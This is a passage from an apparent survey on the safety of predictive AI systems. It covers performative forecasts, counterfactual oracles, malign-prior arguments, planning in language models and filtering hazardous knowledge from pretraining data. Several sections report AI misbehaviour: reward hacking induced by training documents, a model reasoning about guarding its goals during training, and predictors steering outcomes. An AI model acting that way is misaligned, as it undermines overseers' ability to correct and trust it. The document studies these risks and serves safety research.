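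Hubinger and colleagues accept that none of these measures works for arbitrarily difficult requests. They put the limit at roughly what a group of very able people could achieve in ideal conditions over perhaps five years. Beyond that, an AI is the only plausible author, whatever the prompt contains. They hope that work below this limit would be enough to help align stronger systems. They also advise against asking for more than the model can do, because this makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. A user could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results no longer improve.

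A further risk is that the predictor might give some probability to its data coming from a simulation run by a future AI, which could then influence its predictions by changing the simulation. No prompt seems able to rule this out, because anything a user adds could also appear in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think that ruling it out would probably require tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

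The Scientist AI avoids part of the problem by separating claims from facts. Its users ask how likely a statement is to be true, so they don't need to imagine a brilliant author who would assert it. But they get back a probability rather than a research paper, and something else has to propose the statements worth asking about.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can also cause harm when people believe it, because a published forecast can influence the event it describes, as in the bank run mentioned earlier. This influence is usually called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, traces the name to the philosophical term for an utterance that performs an action, such as a promise. In one of its examples, customers change their finances to get a better result from a credit risk model, until the model no longer works.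 *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that such effects are common and occur whenever predictions concern people.

Suppose a trusted predictor announces the chance that a bank will fail. If the announced risk is under 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the announced risk is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 99%. Announcements of 5% and 99% would therefore both be correct. Researchers call each one a fixed point, because it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

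The logarithmic score favors the 99% forecast. That forecast has an expected loss of 0.056, compared with 0.199 for the 5% forecast, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. If a company tried several predictors and kept the one with the best record after release, it would tend to keep one that ruins banks, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

Training on historical data creates no such pressure, because the predictor's answers never affected the past. But *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that historical data also do nothing to discourage a predictor from exploiting its own influence. A predictor that does this and one that ignores its influence could fit the data equally well and behave differently only after release.

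People's ability to reject a bad forecast may not protect them. In the bank example, each depositor does better by withdrawing once the others are likely to withdraw, even though all of them would prefer the bank to survive. Hubinger and colleagues add that if people act only on forecasts that look good, a predictor that searches for fixed points will find predictable futures that look good, whether or not they are good. The most predictable futures may be terrible, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

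### Changing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues investigated whether a better scoring rule could keep forecasters honest, which the researchers define as reporting a fixed point. They proved that even when there is only one fixed point, the report with the best expected score usually differs from it.

A milder version of the bank example shows why. Suppose the true risk is 70% when the announced risk is 70%, and rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the announcement. The forecaster's penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. An honest announcement of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.210. Announcing about 77% raises the true risk to about 71% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.207. The forecast is now wrong by more than five points, but the bank's fate is slightly easier to predict,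 which lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with randomly generated reactions to each forecast. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. Errors of this size were common even though the simulations were simple and each usually had only one fixed point.

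The problem has a partial solution for questions with two outcomes. If outcomes respond to forecasts only up to some known rate, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Under one such rule, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained this way could forecast close contests poorly. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point in the same way when there are three or more outcomes.

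The solution would not save the bank in the first example either. The depositors' reaction jumps at 30%, so there is no limit on how fast the outcome responds. Even a perfectly honest forecaster would have two correct answers to choose from. Strictly proper scores also favour extreme answers in such cases. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, and 60% can never have the best score.

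Another approach is to train the forecaster without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. A training algorithm can hold the true probability fixed while it improves the forecast, then update the probability and repeat. In the first bank example, an initial forecast of 20% leads to a 5% chance of failure, so the algorithm moves to 5% and stays there. If it starts at 40%, it ends at 99%. This procedure doesn't favor predictable disasters, but an honest forecast can still cause the bank to fail, depending on an arbitrary starting guess.

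*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that in many cases, finding forecasts that remain accurate after publication is as easy as ordinary machine learning, but that such forecasts can be useless. For example, a school might predict that every pupil has a 50% chance of passing, give them all the same poor teaching, and see half of them pass. The forecast would match the results without distinguishing one pupil from another.

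*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy, which is to score several predictors against one another so that one can gain only at another's expense. If a forecast of 99% makes the bank's failure easier for everyone to predict, all the predictors improve and none gains an advantage. This works only if the predictors have similar ability, because one with better information could still benefit from steering events toward subjects it understands best.

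### Forecasts that nobody reads

A developer could also score only forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle gives an answer, a random process determines whether anyone will read it. Usually people do, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the process hides the answer, and an automatic system scores it against the outcome with a proper scoring rule.

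Since only hidden answers count, the oracle scores best by giving the probability that would be correct if nobody read it. It must answer before the random process determines whether the answer is hidden, so readers get the same figure. If depositors stay calm when they hear nothing, the oracle reports a 5% risk for the bank and gains nothing by causing a panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst-case assumption that the oracle is superintelligent and wants to escape. Even then, manipulating a reader does not raise its score, provided it cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

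A test of the idea used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the public saw it, a company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on them fell to zero, but its public forecasts remained wrong. For example, it would forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would make 6 without publicity, and the company would then make 7.8. To be correct once published, the forecast would have had to be 10.5.

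Users therefore get a correct answer to a slightly different question, sometimes a more useful one. Suppose a bank has a 60% risk of failure, and regulators rescue any bank whose announced risk is 30% or more, which would cut this bank's risk to 5%. No announced figure can be accurate, because announcing 30% or more lowers the risk to 5%, while announcing less leaves it at 60%. A counterfactual oracle reports 60%, the risk without a warning, which is what the regulators need to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that help prevent those dangers.

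If the system hides 1% of answers, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and people must do without some answers they badly want. An automatic system must also be able to check the outcome. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work has to test it even when the answer stays hidden.

When an oracle's answer is hidden, people must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first will then learn to predict a world that the second has influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests hiding answers only in the imagined world that the machine uses for planning. People then don't have to withhold real answers, but the machine's accuracy depends on how well it can model a situation that never occurs.

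Using several oracles can bring back the original problem. In an example from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each forecast leaves out the influence of the oracle that made it but includes the influence of the other, so the only stable result is a fixed point, where each forecast is accurate given the other. An oracle could avoid this by predicting a world in which nobody can build oracles, but nobody knows how to train one to do so, because developers can't check its forecasts against such a world.

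Hubinger and colleagues considered getting the same effect with a prompt describing a world in which people had agreed to ignore the predictor if a random number generator produced a particular number, and it did. They are pessimistic because such an unlikely result might suggest that an AI had tampered with the generator. They are more hopeful about describing a world with no powerful AI, but that prompt is also unlikely, so it uses up the same limited margin as the disasters above.

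### Publication as an intervention

The Scientist AI accounts for the public's reaction to a forecast but does not let the Predictor choose between fixed points. Bengio and colleagues treat a released forecast as an intervention, an action that can change the future but carries no information about the past. Software around the Predictor can ask two questions that each have one correct answer: how likely the bank is to fail if the system announces a 5% chance of failure, and how likely if it announces 99%.

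The software then looks for announcements that match their own consequences. Both 5% and 99% pass this test, so it chooses between them using a written rule that auditors can inspect, which might favour the less harmful answer. If no announcement passes, it can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. In the example with the regulators, this would be 30%. Announcing 30% triggers the rescue and saves the bank, but the figure is 25 points higher than the Predictor's own forecast given that announcement.

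The drawback is that somebody has to write the rule. Most people would choose the forecast that saves the bank, but the choice is much harder when each forecast would help a different candidate win an election. Hubinger and colleagues observe that rewarding a predictor for producing desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent. In the Scientist AI, people can inspect this part of the agent, but it still steers events. The method also relies on the Predictor's estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, deliberate cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data.

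Some recent work tries to avoid the choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts that state a condition, such as projections of global temperature under different levels of air pollution. A predictor could report a 5% risk that a bank fails if depositors leave their money in and a 99% risk if they withdraw it. If announcements affect the bank only through withdrawals, both figures stay correct whatever anyone publishes. But readers still don't know which condition will hold, and a developer can check only the forecast for the condition that occurs.

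*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle return a set of probabilities rather than one. It proves that a self-consistent set always exists, and that the set contains only the ordinary single answer when publishing the answer doesn't affect the outcome. One version treats all self-fulfilling answers equally, so its set for the bank would have to include both 5% and 99%. Reporting both is more honest than picking one, but a nervous depositor who saw the higher figure might still withdraw.

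### A restriction on use

Careful questioning protects only the people who practise it, which Hubinger and colleagues regard as one of the main difficulties with their approach. Trying a new prompt takes far fewer resources than training a new model, so an employee curious about their great-grandchildren, or about share prices at retirement, might ask about the distant future and read something that a malign AI would have written.

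Predicting humans also does not prevent misuse. A government could ask the predictor for weapon designs from a world in which a global war had stopped the development of advanced AI. The predictor would then imitate human engineers, as it should under this method, and the designs might work.

The approach is also less clearly suited to the strongest models of late 2026, which developers have fine-tuned to act. Hubinger and colleagues think it still applies if fine-tuning works like a very long prompt and only selects which of many possible authors the model imitates. If fine-tuning instead produces an agent, the agent's own aims can shape the answer even when the prompt describes a trustworthy human.

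Conditioning is therefore mainly a restriction on use, like a licence that limits what a hospital may do with a protein model. Unlike a licence, a better prompt also makes the answer safer for an honest user, because it changes whom the predictor imitates. But users have to get the prompt right every time, as with Wentworth's table saw. The measures that would also protect careless users, such as removing AI-written text or scoring only unread forecasts, change how developers train the predictor. These measures resemble the Scientist AI more than careful questioning and, like the Scientist AI, they depend on training that produces a predictor with no goals of its own.

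## Whether skill at prediction brings planning and goals

Yudkowsky and Soares expect any training that produces a good enough predictor to also produce a planner with goals, because predicting capable planners requires a planner's abilities. The evidence is hard to interpret because "planning" can mean several things.

Suppose a text predictor has to continue a letter from a union negotiator. It may represent her goal, a 5% pay rise, as a fact that makes some sentences more likely than others. It may also work out the best way to get the rise, because a skilled negotiator would have done so before writing. The predictor can do both without favouring the rise. It would have a goal of its own only if it chose its words for their effects, for example to persuade its readers to pay more.

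A predictor might also have a goal unrelated to pay, such as keeping its own future errors low, and so favour words that make the rest of the text easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor makes each prediction as accurate as possible without regard to later ones.

An invented language shows how pretraining discourages such steering. Half of its sentences start with "red", followed by the same ten words every time. The other half start with "blue", followed by ten words that are each drawn at random from a list of ten. A predictor that reports the true probability of "red", 50%, has an expected loss of 0.693 on the first word. If it reported 90% instead, that loss would rise to 1.204. Its loss on later words would not fall, because the training text stays the same whatever it reports. But if the predictor wrote its own sentences and developers scored it on predicting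 them, starting with "red" instead of "blue" would reduce its loss over the next ten words by 10 × ln 10, or about 23.

This is a point about incentives, and a network could still end up with goals that its training did not reward.

### Prediction has no human ceiling

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that learning to predict text doesn't limit a language model to about the human level of ability, even though people wrote most of the text. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone can write such a list by choosing primes and multiplying them, but to predict the factors from the product, a model has to factor it. If a factor has 100 digits, guessing each digit at random gives a loss of about 230, whereas a model that could factor the product would have almost no loss.

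Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. A model predicting the text of a scientific paper tries to predict results that scientists had to run an experiment to learn. An essay may take a week to write, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. A perfect predictor would also know which mistakes a writer was about to make, which the writer doesn't know. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can reproduce someone's mistakes without being prone to them. He concludes that such systems probably won't think the way people do, because they are solving a different and harder problem.

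Critics accept that the prediction task has no ceiling but deny that a task's difficulty shows what a model will learn from it. Human brains also try to predict sensory input, a task with no upper limit, yet nobody has learned to predict lottery numbers. A model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever lowers the loss most. Lists of factors are rare in the training text, so learning to factor numbers would hardly lower the loss. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text cannot produce superhuman abilities.

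The critics agree with him about that, so the case that predictors are safe can't rely on them stopping at human ability. The argument gives much less reason to expect predictors to have goals, because a task like factoring a number can be hard without involving any preference about what happens afterwards.

### Strategists inside a hypothesis

Limited capacity offers no protection with an ideal predictor, which could consider every possible explanation of its data. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of those explanations might contain strategic reasoners. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealized starting point for prediction. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that this prior covers all programs that could produce a string of data, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

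Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that predictors elsewhere rely on the Solomonoff prior. They could make their universe's output match a predictor's data until an important question came up, then give the answer that suited them. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a suitable target, a predictor whose users ask what someone would write after thinking in a sealed room for a year and then act on the answer.

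An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it to find the data. The beings can work out for themselves which data matter, so their program might be shorter. If the honest program took 1,000 bits and theirs took 995, theirs would have 32 times the weight, and the predictor would give their program a probability of about 97%. The beings inside that program would be scheming, but the predictor itself would still have no goals.

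One reply is that the predictor would be right to take such beings seriously. If the evidence favours the view that somebody is simulating our world and may interfere, people should believe it too, and it is odd to call the prediction an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this as a view its writer once held and has since partly given up.

Others doubt that the beings could carry out the plan. A central question in the debate over *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* was how the beings could understand a predictor well enough to control it while using less computing power than it has. Defenders of Christiano's argument answer that such gaps in computing power are common, because some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others.

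The objection about computing power is strongest for neural networks. Nobody can run the Solomonoff prior, and a network that used its capacity to simulate a universe would have little left for predicting text. However, the Scientist AI is meant to approximate a posterior that, like the Solomonoff prior, gives shorter explanations more weight, and its safety theorem uses that same posterior to measure danger. If strategic hypotheses had much weight in the posterior, approximating it more closely would not remove the danger. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has slanted the prior, but in Christiano's argument the strategists can influence predictions even if the developer is unbiased.

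### Planning a rhyme

Experiments can test whether real language models plan. Rhyming verse is a convenient test, because a writer often picks the rhyme first and builds the line toward it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's internal activity contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the first word of the new line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

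Haiku is a fine-tuned assistant, so these results don't show that prediction alone leads to planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in pretrained and fine-tuned versions, in *What's the plan?*. When they shifted a model's internal activity at the end of the first line toward a different rhyme, the final word of the second line changed, and so did the words leading up to it. In another test, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words were already leading toward that rhyme. Larger and fine-tuned models generally showed stronger effects, but the pretrained ones showed them too.

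*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare for it. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Suppressing the internal features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Most of the pretrained versions were slightly better at this task than the fine-tuned ones.

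The same models did little planning when writing couplets. They usually retrieved the rhyme only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen tried to make the larger models switch to a new rhyme and succeeded about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme did not lead to it any better than the original words had.

A model can contain information about a future word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and these worked well on the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with another rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models relied throughout on the rhyming word in the first line.

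The experiments show that some language models plan a few words ahead, at least on simple tasks. The models do this planning as part of predicting text. People who write couplets aim for a rhyme, so a model that predicts their writing well may have to do the same. None of the experiments tested whether a model chose words for their effect on a reader.

Models also seem to learn planning piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan where it reduces the loss most, and use different mechanisms for articles than for rhymes. This supports the critics' point that a hard task does not guarantee a general solution. But planning became more common as models grew, and all the models in these three studies are small by the standards of late 2026.

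Fine-tuning may strengthen planning further. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to predict "an" during pretraining, the training text supplies the word anyway. When reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, a bad early choice spoils the rest of the text, which may create more pressure to plan.

### Agents need predictive models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a link between agency and prediction, but it does not show that skill at prediction makes a system an agent. The theorem concerns an agent in a simple, finite environment that can pursue sequences of goals, such as reaching a room, pressing a button there and then reaching another room. It assumes that for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Under that assumption, the agent's choices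 contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to actions.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter tells the agent to press it 100 times and gives it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" if *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" if *k* is 90. It switches at about 70, which reveals the probability that the button works. For a true probability *P*, the error of such an estimate is at most

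√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Agents that can handle longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the environment's behaviour with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

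Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can make perfect choices without those choices revealing even a rough estimate of the probabilities. An agent needs a predictive model only for goals that take several steps.

The theorem does not prove the converse, that a good predictive model must contain an agent. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate how the atmosphere changes without containing a planner. Richens and colleagues also caution that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

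Their result gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. If every capable general agent needs a predictive model, better prediction supplies one of the main things a dangerous agent would need. Richens and colleagues add that an accurate model is enough to find good strategies for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. Someone would still have to supply the objective and a program that searches for strategies, as in the loop that turns a Scientist AI into an agent.

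### Training a model to act

Training a model to act can make it worse at predicting, which suggests that acting and predicting are not a single skill. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The fine-tuned versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token across nine collections of text, including chat transcripts. Further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap.

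The fine-tuned models were much better at predicting their own writing. When they continued text they had written, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the pretrained models. The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. The most common ten-token sequence for each prompt appeared, on average, in 60 of the 100 answers. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent has to keep its own future predictable to carry out a long task. In the invented language, a model that did this would tend to start its sentences with "red".

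They argue that some trade-off of this kind is probably unavoidable. But they tested only one method of fine-tuning, on a few models from 2023 and 2024. That method damaged prediction, but it is still unclear whether learning to act always does.

A later experiment separates the two skills more directly. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model for predicting what it would observe after each action in a simulated household. For comparison, they trained one copy on observations from the wrong moments and another with rewards decided by a coin flip. The results below are for tasks in which the prompt listed the permitted actions.

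| Further training | Correct predictions | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| Correct observations | 57% | 37% |
| Wrong observations | 27% | 35% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% |

Training the model on wrong observations made it much worse at prediction but tripled its success rate. Che and colleagues found that all the trained models compared more possible actions and repeated themselves less, which may explain much of the improvement. When the prompt did not list the permitted actions, the model trained on correct observations succeeded less often (9%) than the one trained on wrong observations (15%).

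Better prediction therefore accounted for little of this model's improvement as an agent. This is evidence against the idea that the two skills always improve together, although a small model doing simulated chores is very different from a system that predicts expert strategists.

### Learning from stories about AI

Pretraining can also make a model behave badly without giving it goals, because the model learns to predict characters who have goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained on human writing may imitate human drives such as self-preservation. When a language model writes an AI's side of a conversation, it draws on what people have written about AIs, including many stories in which machines deceive or rebel.

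Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. They continued a model's pretraining on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but did not demonstrate it, and the model became more likely to exploit such flaws. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the most severe behaviour.

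*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) varied the training text from the start of training, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs made the models' answers more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

A predictor with no goals could produce the same results. If treacherous AIs are more common in its training text, it should predict more treachery from the next AI in a text. Whether the model has goals makes little difference to the risk for someone who connects it to a bank account, since the program acts on the prediction either way. But it affects the remedy, because developers can change which characters a model predicts by changing the training text or the prompt.

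Observations of 2026 models are ambiguous in the same way. Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. GLM-5.3 is trained to act, so this is less striking than it would be in a pure predictor. The reasoning might come from reinforcement learning, from pretraining text about how developers train AIs, or from both. During ordinary pretraining, a model could protect a goal only by making its predictions less accurate.

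### A more direct test

Researchers could use pretrained models alone to test whether predictions depend on their consequences. They could ask about something already settled, such as last year's rainfall in a small town, and change only what the prompt says readers will do with the answer. One version might say that the developers will shut the model down if the figure is high, and another that they will do so if it is low. A disinterested predictor should give the same probabilities in both cases.

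An ordinary text predictor could fail this test without having goals of its own, because it imitates human authors, who might lie about the rainfall if enough depended on it. The test would therefore work best on a predictor trained to judge statements about the world, as in the Scientist AI proposal. With a text predictor, researchers could vary how much of the training text describes AIs that protect themselves, to see how much of the effect comes from imitation. They would also need to run the test on a model deliberately trained to steer its readers, to check that it can detect steering.

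If the probabilities shifted, researchers could use Ma and Rui's method of swapping internal activity to test whether a representation of the consequences caused the shift. A consistent shift that grew with model size and that imitation could not explain would be direct evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Finding no shift would be weaker evidence against it, because steering might appear only in larger models or on questions with higher stakes.

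## Taking an ability out of a general model and showing that it is gone

Even a predictor that has its own goals or is run in a loop could be safe if it lacked an ability it needed to do harm. To rely on this, a developer has to remove the ability and show that it is gone. Both are hard with a general model. Pretraining lowers the loss on every subject in the training text, so a model that learns to predict textbooks, court judgments and computer code also learns some virology and some fraud, even though nobody set out to teach it either.

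After pretraining, companies usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. Much recent research therefore tries to stop models from acquiring dangerous abilities in the first place.

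### Before, during and after training

The simplest method is to run a classifier, a program that sorts documents, over the training text, discard whatever it flags and train a model from scratch on the rest. Under Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, developers would filter out everything about people, but experiments have mostly removed much narrower subjects.

A filter that misses fewer dangerous documents usually discards more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If 10,000 documents in a collection of a million were hazardous, the filter would discard about 22,300 documents, including about 12,500 harmless ones, and 200 hazardous documents would still reach the model.

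Those 200 may matter, because larger models learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried confining the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network that they could later delete. When a training document clearly belongs to the unwanted subject, the algorithm updates only the reserved part. When a document clearly doesn't, the model has to predict it with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Documents that the classifier is unsure about train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

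This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on simple stories in English and Spanish, then removed its ability in Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, but training on those stories still mostly changed the reserved part of the network. A filter that missed the same stories removed much less of the model's Spanish.

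They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At equal skill in other subjects, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text, including one whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. However, it was about 6% slower to learn everything else. Both models are tiny by current standards, although less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as its size grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

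Unlearning is meant to erase knowledge that a model already has. One technique, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal activity, but it still processes other text normally. A developer can do this without training a new model, but the effect tends to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and only creates the illusion of having changed it. Shilov and colleagues compared how much new biology text different models needed to catch up with an ordinary model. The model that had unlearned biology needed 13 million tokens, while the model with the deleted part and the model with the stricter filter each needed 92 million.

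### Models that never learned the biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, training each on 550 billion tokens. They did not fine-tune the models to follow instructions, so the results apply to something close to a pure predictor.

Their filter searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those containing at least two of them. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

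The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. Guessing randomly among the four options should score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They had trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50%, only four points more than choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology. So they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also prepared a version of the test that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options.

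On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

The ignorance also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't affect it either, although this quickly undid circuit breaking. That matters because organisations often retrain a model on their own documents without meaning to change its safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms.

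The filtered models lacked facts but could still understand biology texts, and they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that search tools can also supply what training left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model then adds little, because a person could use the same search tool directly. They also see a use for this weakness, since a company could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users, such as virologists at a hospital. The model alone could not help a poisoner, but the safety of the whole service would depend on who gets access.

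The researchers also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, expecting this to make the true facts harder to teach than if they were only left out. They had a language model rewrite biology documents with errors and mixed these into the training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better.

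Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on text filtered to remove harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies, which require no precise knowledge. If so, a developer might be able to keep knowledge of a particular virus out of a predictor but could hardly keep out knowledge of lying, which appears in novels, court reports and most histories.

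### A small drop and a large one

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. A medium-sized model's score on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25%. The researchers call this a reduction of a third because the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

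If the model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, *k* was 11.6% without filtering and 7.7% with it. This is a modest effect, and the model could answer few of the weapons questions even without filtering. Standard tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on its own test and still be a poor filter. They compared classifiers on test documents written by language models. The best one needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they used it only to recheck what a lighter classifier had flagged. Filtering with both slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, whereas filtering with the lighter classifier alone lowered it. They think the test documents may have been too unlike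 real training text.

Rathi and Radford got a much larger effect by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. A newspaper article about a hospital's finances might contain one sentence about a drug's dose. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole article, while a token filter can hide just the medical words. Short fragments are worth removing because models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

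They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving biology, training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the effect was much weaker, and the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. After being fine-tuned to answer questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

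The effect grew with model size. If the factor were still 7,000 for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that model would be about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations, which is less than a thousandth of what Aguirre estimates for GPT-4. But this is an extrapolation, because the experiment only tested far smaller models.

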